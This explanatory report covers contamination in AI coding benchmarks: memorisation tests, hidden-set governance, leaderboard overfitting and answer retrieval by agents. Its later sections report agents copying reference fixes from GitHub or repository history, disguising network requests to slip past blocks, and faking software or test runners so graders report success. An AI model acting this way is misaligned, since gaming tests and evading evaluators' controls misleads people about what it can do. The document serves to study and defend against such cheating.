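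They give no margins of error, but the formula for comparing pass rates also applies here. For o3, the 7-point difference between Verified and the rest of SWE-bench is within the range of chance, while the drops of 17 and 21 points are well outside it. Nine of the ten models did better on Verified than on the rest of SWE-bench, but this adds less support than it seems to because all ten answered the same questions.

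Besides memory, clearer bug reports could also explain the larger drops. OpenAI's reviewers had selected the Verified items partly for their clear instructions, and a clear bug report makes it easier to guess the right file. Some reports even mention a file path or an import statement that reveals the location. Liang and colleagues repeated the analysis without those reports, and o3 still scored 70% on Verified, compared with 47% on the other projects. Those explicit clues therefore can't explain the remaining gap, but the general clarity of the reports still might.

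In another test, they deleted the functions that each fix had changed and asked the models to write them again. They measured what share of the five-token sequences in each model's output also appeared in the fixed code (tokens are words, parts of words or symbols). Claude 4 Opus reached 34.9% on Verified and 18.2% on the newer issues from the same projects.

A fix usually leaves most of a function unchanged, so a model that remembers only the old version can still produce code that overlaps heavily with the fixed one. Liang and colleagues compared the output with both versions and found that, on Verified, the OpenAI models' output was generally less than two percentage points closer to the fixed code than to the faulty code. Much of the overlap therefore reflects familiarity with the function rather than knowledge of how to repair it.

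In their most direct test of memory, Liang and colleagues gave models the code just before a changed passage and checked whether the models continued with the fix, character for character. o3-mini reproduced at least one changed passage in 11.7% of the Verified items, and Claude 4 Opus did so in 31.6%. These are large shares, but many Verified fixes change only a line or two, and sometimes the correct line is the natural one to write next. The test covered only Verified, so there is no comparison to show how often that happens.

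### A stricter comparison

Yang and colleagues tested in 2026 whether the file-guessing gap would persist in a fairer comparison. They paired Verified items with ordinary bug fixes from the same projects. The fixes in each pair were less than about a year apart, their numbers of changed files differed by at most one, and their issues differed in length by at most 200 words. The researchers chose from 5,172 fixes and matched 199 pairs before looking at any model's answers.

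They then removed every pair in which either issue revealed the name of a file that the fix had changed. Such clues appeared in 31.7% of the benchmark issues and 28.6% of the others, so this step removed nearly half the pairs. They removed one more because both of its fixes addressed the same bug. That left 100 pairs from ten projects.

GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash could each list up to three files per issue. GPT-4.1 included a correct file for 71% of the benchmark items and 61% of the controls, a gap of 10 points. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so for 64% and 57%, a gap of 7 points. The researchers estimated the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the 100 pairs at random and recalculating the gap. The 95% intervals ran from −3 to +23 points for GPT-4.1 and from −7 to +21 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Both include zero, so neither model showed a clear advantage on benchmark items.

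The result does not refute Liang and colleagues, because both gaps are in the direction they found and the intervals are wide enough to include a substantial effect. Judging by the width of GPT-4.1's interval, an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 10 points would require about 350 pairs. SWE-bench Verified has only 500 items, and if half of them failed the file-name check again, about 250 would remain, so the benchmark may be too small to settle the matter this way.

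Even a clear gap would need careful interpretation. The control fixes were public before GPT-4.1's training cutoff, so the model may have seen them too. The test therefore measures whether a model is more familiar with benchmark items than with similar public fixes. If it had memorised both equally well, the gap would be zero. The Verified items may also have clearer issues than the controls, which were matched on issue length but not clarity.

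Yang and colleagues also tried to measure whether models could reproduce the fixes. They told the model which file to change and asked for the key code. A program looked for an exact copy of a distinctive line from the real fix, ignoring spacing. Many fixes had no line distinctive enough to use, which left only 42 pairs. The program found a match in 3 of the 168 answers.

Two of the researchers read a sample of the answers to check the scorer. They agreed that five answers showed knowledge of the specific fix, but the scorer had caught only one. Both of its matches for DeepSeek-V4-Flash were false alarms. Because the scorer failed validation, Yang and colleagues did not use it to draw conclusions about how often models reproduce fixes. The five-token overlap in the earlier study needs the same kind of check, because an automatic score can miss real recall and mistake ordinary code for it.

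### Could the answers have reached the model at all?

Showing that a model could have seen the answers is easier than showing that it did. Yang and colleagues rated how open the training, retrieval and harness routes were for each of the nine leaderboard setups in their audit. They called a route closed only if they had complete evidence that the answers could not get through, and recorded it as unknown if they had no evidence either way.

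Each of the nine setups was rated on training, retrieval and the harness, and none of the 27 ratings was "closed". Training was partly open for all nine, because the researchers could not establish in general whether the answers had come out before a model's training data ended. Retrieval was open for seven setups and partly open for two. The harness was open for four, partly open for two and unknown for three.

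The researchers confirmed only the four harness leaks as incidents. CORE-Bench Hard, for example, left agents free to search for answers, but the researchers could not tell whether any agent had found one. Incidents were also hard to judge. Two researchers rated everything independently before discussing their differences. They agreed on 90 of 117 detailed judgments, but initially on only four of the nine verdicts about whether an incident had occurred.

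### Disguising the code

In their main experiment, Chen and colleagues kept the same bugs but made the repositories look unfamiliar. If a model depends on recognising the code, its score should fall even though the task is the same.

The researchers rewrote the issue, renamed the project's files, classes and functions, changed the order of code within files, and rewrote code near the bug so that it looked different but behaved the same way. For instance, Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`. A translation program showed the model the new names and changed the names in its commands back to the originals. After changing the code itself, the researchers ran the tests to confirm that the bug was still there and everything else still worked.

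| Model | Original code | Disguised code | Drop (points) | Increase in actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 8.4 | 62% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 11.2 | 76% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 6.0 | 116% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% | 14.4 | 81% |

All four models did worse and took more steps. Gemini had the largest drop, but Chen and colleagues tested it only on the 300 items with the strongest signs of leakage, so its result isn't directly comparable with the others. For the two models whose actions they analysed by type, more than 80% of the extra steps went into finding and understanding the relevant code. On one Django item, a model took 217 steps, up from 37, but produced the same fix.

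Most of the drop in scores came from the new names. Renaming alone lowered the scores of the three models tested on all 500 items by 6.0 to 7.4 points. Rewriting the issue lowered DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score by 2 points and made no difference to the other two, which suggests that the scores did not depend much on the models recognising the wording of the bug report.

But renaming also removes useful information. A programmer can infer something about what a piece of code does from the name "Query", while "Ledger" suggests a different purpose. A person who had never seen Django might also work more slowly with the new names.

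To check whether the disguise simply made the work harder, Chen and colleagues tried it on 110 SWE-rebench items that were newer than GPT-5.4-mini. The model solved 19 of them (17.27%) both with and without the disguise. This suggests that the disguise didn't make the items harder, but the sample is too small to be conclusive. On Verified, the model solved about a quarter fewer items with the disguise. The same proportional drop on the newer set would be only four or five items, which random variation could have hidden. The researchers also tested only one model this way.

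The number of steps is better evidence for their explanation. It rose by 8% on the newer items, compared with 76% on Verified, so the disguise seems to have slowed GPT-5.4-mini far more when it removed something familiar. But the model could have been familiar with well-known projects such as Django from years of public code and discussion, without having seen the benchmark's answers. The distinction may not matter much to a company that wants to use a model on its own private code, because the model will not recognise that code in either case.

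### Which claims does the evidence support?

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Record of what was public and when | The model could have seen the answer | Whether it did |
| Gap between public and hidden scores | The model does better on the public items than chance would explain | Whether memory or easier items caused the gap |
| Questioning by someone who knows the answer | The model remembers a particular item, if it supplies details that the questions did not contain | How many items it remembers, unless there is a control group |
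| Comparison with similar public fixes | The model knows more about benchmark items than about the controls | Whether it saw both in training, and whether the benchmark issues were clearer |
| Disguised code | The score depends partly on familiar names and code | Whether the model knew the fix |

None of these methods measures how many points contamination adds to a score. A model may remember a fix it could have written anyway, or remember one too poorly to pass the tests. OpenAI wrote in February that improvements on Verified "increasingly reflect how much the model was exposed to the benchmark". Its published examples support the narrower claim that all three models had learned at least some of the benchmark's material.

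An AI developer could directly measure the effect of seeing the items by training two otherwise identical models, one with the benchmark's items and their copies in its training data and one without, and comparing their scores. For a leading model, that would mean paying for a second full training run. Using small models would be cheaper, but larger models may memorise more, so the result might not apply to them.

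## How long does a hidden set stay useful, and who should hold it?

Hidden items avoid many of these difficulties, but they don't stay useful indefinitely. Every score on a hidden set gives developers some information about it, and anyone who tests a closed model has to send the items to servers outside their control. Even when the set is new, secrecy prevents outsiders from checking whether the items are any good.

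### Picking the best of many scores

Suppose 50 teams each test one system on the 276 commercial items of SWE-Bench Pro, and every system has a true pass rate of 50%, meaning it would solve half of an endless supply of similar items. The standard error of one score is √(0.25/276), or 3.0 percentage points. The highest of 50 independent scores is, on average, about 2.25 standard errors above the true rate. The winner would therefore score about 57%, 7 points above its true rate, even though it is no better than the other 49.

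The same thing happens if one company tests 50 equally good versions of its system and reports the best score. With 858 items the excess would be 3.8 points, and with 10,000 it would be 1.1. Going from 50 entries to 500 on the 276 items would raise the excess only from about 7 points to 9.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes this practice on Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks chatbots by users' votes. A few companies tested several variants privately and published only the best. In a simulation, testing 20 variants raised the top score by about 50 points on the site's rating scale. If the variants differ in quality, part of such a gain is real because the company publishes a better model, but the rest is luck and would disappear in a fresh test.

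Real systems also tend to fail on the same items, which makes the effect smaller. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, compared 66 image classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with the 62% expected if their errors were independent. A test that happens to be easy for one system is probably easy for the others too, so luck raises or lowers all the scores together and gives the winner less of an advantage.

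If the item results of every two entries have a correlation of *ρ*, the winner's expected excess is multiplied by √(1 − *ρ*). The ImageNet figures imply a correlation of about 0.6. If coding systems' results were as strongly correlated, the 7 points in the example would fall to about 4.

### When each score shapes the next entry

The calculation assumes that the teams choose their entries in advance. In practice, developers look at a score, change something and test again, which can gradually fit a system to the quirks of one set of items. Statisticians call this adaptive overfitting. For *k* entries chosen in advance and tested on *n* items, the largest error grows roughly as √(log(*k*)/*n*). If each entry can depend on earlier scores, the error can grow as fast as √(*k*/*n*). Going from 50 entries to 5,000 would multiply the first error by about 1.5 and the second by 10.

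*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows how a contestant could exploit leaderboard scores in a contest with yes-or-no answers. The contestant submits many sets of random answers and discards those that score below half. On each question, the final entry gives the majority answer among the remaining sets. Each remaining set agrees with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages. In a simulation with 4,000 hidden answers, the final entry scored well on the leaderboard but no better than chance on 8,000 other questions.

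This attack wouldn't work directly on a coding benchmark, because random code almost never passes the tests. A total score on 276 items can also take only 277 values, so it carries at most about 8 bits of information, far too little to reconstruct the fixes. But developers can still use the score to choose between prompts, tools or training methods. Results for each item would carry up to 276 bits, so whoever holds a hidden set can make it last longer by reporting only totals.

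Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, propose a stricter filter called Thresholdout. It compares a system's results on the open training data with its results on the hidden set. If the two are close, the developer learns only that they are close. If they differ by too much, the developer gets the hidden-set result with random noise added. The number of safe queries grows exponentially with the size of the hidden set, as long as the filter doesn't detect overfitting too many times.

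Scale could adapt this idea by telling developers only whether their held-out score is in line with their public one. The mathematical guarantee wouldn't fully carry over, because it assumes both sets are random samples from the same source, and Scale took its public and held-out items from different repositories.

Blum and Hardt's own remedy, the Ladder, is for leaderboards. It releases a new score only if that score beats the participant's previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise repeats the old score, so participants can't learn from small fluctuations. The leaderboard's error grows no faster than the cube root of log(*k*)/*n*, even if participants base every entry on earlier scores.

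One version of the Ladder sets the margin at the standard error of the difference between the two submissions' scores. On 276 items, if two versions of a system get different results on a fifth of the items, the margin is about 2.7 points. Some real improvements would go unreported, but a set this small can't reliably detect them. When Blum and Hardt reran 1,785 submissions to a photo-rating contest through the Ladder, the top ten barely changed.

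A participant can weaken the Ladder by opening several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of test items needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. An AI company could gain the same advantage by entering many models under different names.

### How much overfitting happens in practice?

The contest platform Kaggle shows participants their scores on one part of the test data during a contest, then ranks them on another part at the end. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared the two scores across 120 contests and found little overfitting, even in contests with up to 35,000 submissions. Among the best submissions, the effect was typically under one percentage point of accuracy.

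Many researchers had expected a worse result, and *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) reports that its authors were "deeply surprised." One explanation is that the models are similar to each other. Blum and Hardt suggest another, that participants who check only whether a new entry clearly beats their previous best are in effect unknowingly following the Ladder.

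In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) deliberately overfitted to test data. They trained 36,000 models for image and language tasks. From each batch of 30 settings, they picked one winner using separate validation data and another using the test data. Choosing on the test data raised scores on all five benchmarks, but the gain was small compared with the variation from splitting the data differently. Rankings hardly changed when every model was chosen this way. Comparing a model tuned on the test data with one that wasn't would still be unfair, so unequal access to the test data is a greater risk to a leaderboard than reuse by everyone.

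Hidden coding sets are much smaller than most of the tests in this research. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) puts the typical machine-learning test set at 10,000 examples or more, and Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 as a reasonable minimum to protect against overfitting. Several of the Kaggle contests with large gaps had very small test sets, and one used only 90 examples for its running leaderboard.

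Kaggle participants also had the test questions all along, but not the answers. Working out a hundred thousand answers by hand is rarely practical, but an AI company could easily pay engineers to solve 276 coding items.

### Testing a model reveals the items

A closed model runs on servers owned by its developer or a cloud company. During a test, the harness sends those servers the instruction and the contents of every file the agent opens. The evaluator can keep the reference solution and hidden tests private by running the grader separately. A contract can forbid the developer from keeping or training on the material that is sent, but the evaluator can't see whether the developer complies. Scale has tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on its commercial items, so it has already sent parts of that private code to servers it doesn't control.

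OpenAI got much more than that with FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. The research organisation Epoch AI announced it in November 2024 without saying that OpenAI had paid for it. In December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 25.2%, up from a previous best of 2.0%. Epoch disclosed the funding at about the same time. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* relays a claim that the more than 60 mathematicians who helped write the problems had not known of OpenAI's involvement.

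Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and had access to the problems and solutions, except for a planned holdout of 50. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's permission to share the problems or reveal OpenAI's role. It could tell contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work, and admitted that it should have done so more systematically.

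In the online discussion *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch's Tamay Besiroglu wrote that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material. One reader replied, "Get that agreement in writing", and offered to bet at even odds that OpenAI would refuse. A developer could also benefit from the problems without training on them, by using them to choose between versions of a model. OpenAI denied using the problems to guide the development of o1 or o3.

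Epoch promised that in future it would disclose funding and access from the start. It kept the solutions to the 50 holdout problems from OpenAI. Besiroglu had described this set as unseen by OpenAI, but under the published terms OpenAI would receive the problem statements. OpenAI could still pay mathematicians to solve them, though each problem would take hours or days.

The holdout is also too small to detect anything but a large effect. If a model scored 25% on the other 250 problems, chance could plausibly explain a score up to 13 points lower on the 50 held-out problems.

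OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of FrontierMath, but by June 2026 Anthropic's Fable 5 had overtaken OpenAI's models to lead the benchmark, with 87% on the main set and 88% on the hardest problems. These later scores don't show whether OpenAI's access helped o3 in 2024.

### What if the hidden items are broken?

The June 2026 results came with a repaired edition of the benchmark. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that an audit had found "small but critical errors" in 42% of the problems. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12. Scores rose for all models, while their ranking stayed similar. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the new edition has 338 problems, 12 of them public. Outside mathematicians would have needed special access to check the other 326.

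Outsiders know even less about the hidden items in SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI's July 2026 audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, covers only the 731 public ones. Its two reviews found 27.4% and 34.1% of these broken. Scale built the held-out set by a similar process. If the same rates apply there, between 235 and 293 of its items are broken. The true number could differ, because the held-out items come from other repositories, whose tests may be better or worse.

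No one appears to have published results on the 858 held-out items or checks of them. Deng and colleagues said at the launch that they were keeping the set to test for overfitting later. On the benchmark's website, they reserve it for "future analysis and internal evaluations" and rule out publishing its results on the public leaderboards. That text was still there in October 2026. Scale may have run overfitting tests internally.

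Scale doesn't seem to have moved any of the items into the public set either. *ContextWeaver* (2026), a paper on memory for AI agents, describes the public release as 642 tasks from 11 repositories, compared with the original 731 tasks from the same number of repositories.

Broken items wouldn't ruin a comparison between the two sets if both had similar error rates, since they would lower both scores by about the same amount. Different error rates could create a gap that looked like contamination, or hide a gap that contamination had caused. Scale would therefore need to audit the held-out items before using them, as intended, to check for contamination.

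### Who should hold the items?

A developer can keep its own hidden set, as OpenAI does with the unreleased part of GDPval, and test its own models without sending anything outside the company. Besiroglu argued that AI companies benefit greatly from uncontaminated tests, and a company that wants to know whether its model is dangerous has good reason to keep its test clean. But a company that publishes the score is grading its own work, and competitors are unlikely to give it their models to test.

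Vendors such as Scale have the staff to write good items and a commercial interest in keeping them secret. They may also have ties to the companies whose models they rank. Meta bought a 49% stake in Scale in 2025, and in October 2026 Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 topped Scale's public leaderboard. There is no evidence that Meta has seen the hidden items, but outsiders cannot confirm that it hasn't.

A vendor can reduce this problem by letting someone else run the tests. Cognition, which enters its own models on FrontierCode, has given its 132 unpublished tasks to Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI systems. According to its *Coding Agent Index Methodology*, Artificial Analysis runs them with Cognition's tests and grading criteria but chooses its own judge model. This gives the public a second set of scores, though any fault in the tests would affect both.

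An evaluator with access can also find faults. Artificial Analysis, for example, reworded 127 of the 1,306 grading criteria in Scale's SWE-Atlas-QnA, a benchmark of questions about code, to get more consistent verdicts.

Independent evaluators have less reason to favour a particular model, but they need funding, and Epoch's arrangement with OpenAI shows how a funder can end up owning the test. Several funders, a published contract and a rule that no funder sees the items would greatly reduce this risk. The evaluator would still have to send the instructions to developers' servers whenever it tested a closed model.

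Government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute already test leading models before release. They have experience keeping secrets and don't sell AI products. But a government may want its own country's companies to do well, and foreign developers may not trust it with their models. Institutes in several countries could each hold a separate set, so that a biased institute's results would stand out from the others'.

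For a public leaderboard, an independent evaluator that owns its items seems the best of these choices. Readers would still have to trust its claims about the quality of the items, unless it let someone else check them.

### Checking the items without giving them away

The simplest way to audit the held-out set is to let a few outside engineers inspect a random sample under a confidentiality agreement. If they found 30 broken items in a sample of 100 of the 858 items, the true share would probably be between 21% and 39%, which is precise enough to show whether the held-out set has problems on the scale of the public one. Auditors might leak what they saw, but the holder could choose people who don't work for AI developers and retire the sampled items afterwards.

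Confidential computing would protect the items during the test. Some processors can run a program in a sealed area of memory that even the machine's owner can't read, and can produce a signed record of which program is running. The developer would load its model and the evaluator would load the items, both encrypted, and only the total score would come out.

This is harder for a leading model that runs on many chips, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from sealed processors. Still, imperfect protection is better than sending the items in readable form. Sealing the items wouldn't show whether they were sound, but an auditor's checking program could run inside the sealed area and report only the number of faults.

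The holder can also publish the items once it has finished using them. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) recommends keeping several test sets for a series of contests and, after each round, turning the old one into a validation set for use during development. Publication would let outsiders check the items behind past scores. The holder could prove that it hadn't altered them by publishing a cryptographic hash at the start. This is a short code computed from the files, and it would no longer match if anyone changed them.

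Releasing items regularly uses up questions that are expensive to write, and smaller batches give noisier scores. If Scale split its held-out set into four equal batches, the standard error of a score near 50% would double from 1.7 points to 3.4. But a set that Scale never reports on is no use to outsiders, and a quarter of it would be enough for a first public audit.

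## How do published answers reach an agent during the test?

A model that never trained on an item's published fix can still find it during the test, either on the web or in the project's version history. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, points out that this can happen even on a benchmark newer than the model. The fix is usually online by the time anyone can turn it into an item, so choosing recent items doesn't prevent this.

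### Where the answers are

When a benchmark's makers return a repository's files to their state before the fix, later versions stay in its history unless somebody removes them. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) describes this leak in SWE-Bench Pro's public containers, the packaged environments where agents work. An agent can read the later changes there with the same tools that programmers use to look up earlier ones.

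Removing the history is easy to get wrong. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) compares harnesses and includes the 300 items of SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers several programming languages. The software that built the environments removed later history only from Python repositories. Some instructions also included a pull request number that agents could use to find the fix.

An agent with internet access can look for the fix in more places. The merged pull request and the corrected file are on the site that hosts the project. Package registries, the services from which programmers install software, carry later releases that include the fix. Web archives and copies of the benchmark may also contain it.

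### How often do agents find them?

In 2025, published answers seemed to reach agents only rarely. CAISI searched the logs of its own SWE-bench Verified runs, in which agents had internet access to install software. OpenAI's o3 had read a newer version of the code and used it to pass 2 of 498 items. CAISI found no such case for the other four models it checked, which included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Opus 4 opened some later changes in the stored history, but never the fix for the item it was working on. CAISI warns that its search tool may have missed cases.

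Reports from 2026 describe much more access to published answers during tests. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, Datacurve audited runs on existing benchmarks when it released DeepSWE. It found that Claude had passed some items by reading the answer, and labelled these passes "CHEATED". Datacurve traced the problem to the repository history inside SWE-Bench Pro's containers.

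Cursor, which sells a coding agent and trains its own model, Composer, published a more detailed measurement in June 2026. It ran Claude Opus 4.8, at its highest reasoning setting, once on each of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public items. Another AI system, which did not see whether each attempt had passed, then read the instruction and the full record of the attempt and judged whether the agent had retrieved the known answer.

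Jain reports in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that the auditor attributed 63% of the passes to retrieval. In 57% of all attempts, the model found the merged pull request or the corrected file on the web and reproduced the fix almost word for word. In 9%, it took the fix from the stored history. In one run, for which Jain does not name the model, the agent found a copy of SWE-bench that showed both the hidden tests and the reference solution.

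Cursor then closed both channels and reran the benchmark. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Composer 2.5's fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

Opus 4.8's score fell much less than one might expect from the 63%. About 400 of its passes involved retrieval, but it lost only about 100 passes when the channels were closed. If closing them did not affect its other passes, the model could have solved roughly three-quarters of the retrieved items without looking up the answer. The 14-point fall is therefore a better estimate than the 63% of how much retrieval added to its score.

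Even that estimate is approximate, because an agent without the web also loses documentation and other legitimate help. As a rough check, the older Claude Opus 4.6's score changed by less than 1 point on both SWE-Bench Pro and SWE-bench Multilingual, so the closed environment does not seem to have made the items themselves much harder. But a newer model may make better use of documentation and so be hurt more by losing it.

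The Multilingual results below are for each model's highest listed reasoning setting, except that Composer has only one.

| Model | Open environment | Closed environment | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.16% | 82.03% | 9.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.80% | 80.47% | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.33% | 76.06% | 0.3 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.15% | 71.60% | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 77.80% | 74.40% | 3.4 |
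| GPT-5.4 | 79.00% | 75.20% | 3.8 |

GPT models generally had smaller gaps than the newest Claude models, and GPT-5.5's gap was no larger than GPT-5.4's. Jain gives no margins of error, and on 300 items a gap of 3 or 4 points could be partly chance. But all 18 combinations of model and reasoning setting that Jain lists did worse in the closed environment. The ranking also changed, and Opus 4.6 at its highest setting rose from 15th to 8th because its score barely fell.

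Cursor has a commercial interest because it competes with the companies whose models it tested, and the post recommends private benchmarks such as Cursor's own CursorBench. However, it also reported an unfavorable result for its own model, which had the largest fall on SWE-Bench Pro. A bigger problem is that the rates depend on the setup. Models tried to retrieve answers more often when Cursor told them to keep working without stopping. Cursor had also downloaded its SWE-bench environments before the benchmark's maintainers removed later history from them. Jain does not report how often human reviewers agreed with the auditor.

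*Claw-SWE-Bench* tested the effect of the stored history separately by removing it and rerunning eight models on the 300 Multilingual items. None improved. Claude Opus 4.7's score fell by 8.0 points, Kimi 2.6's by 5.0 and Qwen 3.6-flash's by 2.0. Opus 4.7 lost more than it did in Cursor's test, which also blocked web access, so a rate measured in one harness may not hold in another.

### What happened on SWE-Bench Pro V2?

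SWE-Bench Pro's makers found the same problem while repairing the benchmark. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that an unnamed leading model copied reference solutions word for word from GitHub, the site that hosts most open-source projects, on 351 of the original 731 items and passed. With GitHub blocked, it passed only 237 of those items.

The 114 lost passes amount to about 16% of the benchmark, close to the 14-point fall that Cursor measured for Opus 4.8. Some may be due to chance, since a model does not always pass an item it has passed before, but chance should also turn some failures into passes. Dan and colleagues cite counts of both kinds of change from SWE-Bench Pro Verified, a separate repair of the benchmark. After its makers blocked the leaks, 186 of one model's passes became failures and only 15 failures became passes, an imbalance that chance alone would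 not produce.

Retrieval was much less common on the finished V2. Dan and colleagues ran Claude Opus 5 on the 642 remaining items with network access. The model contacted code-hosting sites in 32 runs (5.0%), and in 25 of these it downloaded the repository it was supposed to repair.

The 5% figure is not evidence that newer models have mostly stopped looking up answers. The earlier figure came from an unnamed model on the original items, before the repairs, and the two counts measure different things. A run can contact a code host without copying anything, and it can find an answer through a package registry or a web archive without contacting a code host.

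### Why do models go looking?

Agents may look for published answers partly because of how companies train them. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. In coding, the reward usually comes from passing the tests. If the environment contains the answer, the model earns the same reward for finding it as for working it out.

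During a training run at Poolside, a company that trains coding models, a model's score on SWE-Bench Pro jumped by 20% over a weekend to about 64%. That was high enough for first place on the leaderboard, but the model showed no similar improvement on other benchmarks. In *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, Adams, Patankar and Martin traced the jump to fixes that were available in the repositories' stored history. After Poolside removed the history, the model searched GitHub and then other websites.

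Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, tested models on unseen problems in an environment that could not leak the answer. Nearly every model still tried to recover it, mostly on the hardest problems. Gui argues that models learned this shortcut in training environments that leaked answers. That they kept searching fits this explanation, but a model could also look for an existing fix because programmers often do.

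A model can also infer from the test environment that a fix exists. One item in SWE-bench Multilingual comes from a 2019 bug in jq, a tool for processing data. The environment contained a later version of jq, so the agent could not reproduce the bug. The agent concluded that somebody had already fixed the bug and began searching for the fix.

### Closing the channels

Trimming the history is the easiest control, but it doesn't stop agents from finding answers on the web. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit research organisation, gives agents a new history with a single entry. It moves the original to a hidden folder and restores it for grading, according to its paper *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. Keeping the original in the environment while the agent works is riskier than deleting it, because some of the models in Gui's test searched the whole file system for newer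 code or hidden tests.

Evaluators restrict the network to different degrees. CAIS blocks GitHub's addresses and warns that more capable models may find other ways around its safeguards. When Poolside tried a similar block, agents turned to package registries, web archives and another code-hosting site. The block also interfered with installing software and running the grader, both of which needed GitHub. Cursor blocks everything except package registries, but a registry may offer a later release that contains the fix.

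A complete block on internet access is more reliable. CAISI has moved its coding evaluations fully offline. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes runs with no network access and no history from after the original issue, and Epoch AI notes that DeepSWE's agents also work without the internet. A model on a company's servers still needs a connection to the harness, so Dan and colleagues allow only that connection. They also turn off web tools that the harness runs outside the container, because a block inside the container would not affect them. In one run, Gemini 3.8 Flash disguised a request for software as traffic to the model's server, and the block stopped it.

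Cutting off the network led some agents to cheat in another way. When they could not download software the project needed, they made a fake version and put it where the grader would find it. The original harness graded answers in the same container where the agent had worked, so anything the agent had changed there could affect the result. Dan and colleagues demonstrate the problem with a scripted agent that repairs nothing but passes by replacing the program that runs the tests with one that always reports success.

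V2 therefore copies only the agent's code changes into a clean container and runs the tests there. Solutions that relied on fake software outside those changes passed in the original container but failed in the clean one. An agent can also put fake software in the changes themselves, such as an imitation of a missing library, and it would then be copied too, so Dan and colleagues check the submitted changes for signs of it. A fix that the agent retrieved still passes in a clean container, because the copied code is real and works.

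Evaluators can catch copied fixes by reviewing transcripts, the records of everything an agent did. Most use another model for this because the transcripts are long. CAISI's reviewer models were more reliable when given the intended solution and examples of what did and did not count as cheating. CAISI also combines the verdicts of several reviewers to reduce the effect of any one model's mistakes. Adams and colleagues found that their judges were effective at detecting specific kinds of cheating, but only kinds Poolside already knew about. Reviewing a transcript also can't show whether a fix the agent wrote without searching came from memory.

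None of this tells the agent what the rules are. When Poolside changed its instructions to explicitly ban copying solutions, retrieval became less common but did not stop. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends stating only rules that the evaluator means to enforce, because a model that obeys an unenforced rule is at a disadvantage against one that ignores it.

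### Is looking something up cheating?

Programmers regularly search the web, and good ones check whether somebody has already solved a problem before starting on it. Adams and colleagues call web search a vital ability for an agent and argue that blocking it would make the test less like the product people use. Jain also thinks some evaluations should allow web access.

Adams and colleagues describe an agent working on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, where it had to reproduce a program that draws realistic images. The agent found a small, well-known program that did something similar on its author's website, and used it for inspiration without copying it directly. This case is hard to classify because finding a related problem that someone has solved is part of good engineering.

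CAISI replies that a programmer fixing a new bug can't look ahead to see how someone else will fix it. This seems right for SWE-bench, because people use its scores to predict how well a model will fix bugs that nobody has fixed yet. It is less convincing for a company that runs an old version of open-source software, because copying the official fix may be its best option. A benchmark could reasonably measure the ability to copy an existing fix as well as the ability to write a new one, but it should score the two separately.

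Artificial Analysis leaves internet access open to preserve ordinary web use, and gives a score of zero to attempts that obtained the answer. On FrontierCode, it uses Cognition's scanner, which checks each transcript against fixed rules. An attempt automatically scores zero if the agent opened the original pull request or downloaded the project's own solution. Downloading something from a copy of the repository is more ambiguous, so a language model reviews any passing attempt that did this to determine whether it should score zero.

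A language model reviews every passing Terminal-Bench attempt, with access to the reference solution and tests. Its instructions include the rule "Judge what the agent obtained, not where it connected." An agent may install packages and read documentation. It may also search for the solution, as long as it fails to find it and then works out the answer itself. If it finds the solution, it scores zero, even if it rewrites the answer in its own words or also does real work on the task.

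Terminal-Bench's *leaderboard integrity update* requires transcripts for all passing attempts on its public leaderboard and lets submitters challenge the judge's verdicts. Terminal-Bench adopted these rules after several incidents. In one, an agent called ForgeCode downloaded solutions from the internet and put them in the notes it prepared for itself before starting work. Terminal-Bench changed the affected scores to zero. Developers who give their own agents the answers are removed from the leaderboard.

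Research agents, which answer questions by searching the web, raise the same problem of deciding what counts as contamination. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes between finding only a benchmark's name or an item's identifier, finding the context of a question, and finding the question together with its answer. Terminal-Bench's rule clearly covers the last case. A page that discusses the problem without giving the answer is harder to judge, since it may narrow the search as much as a colleague's hint.

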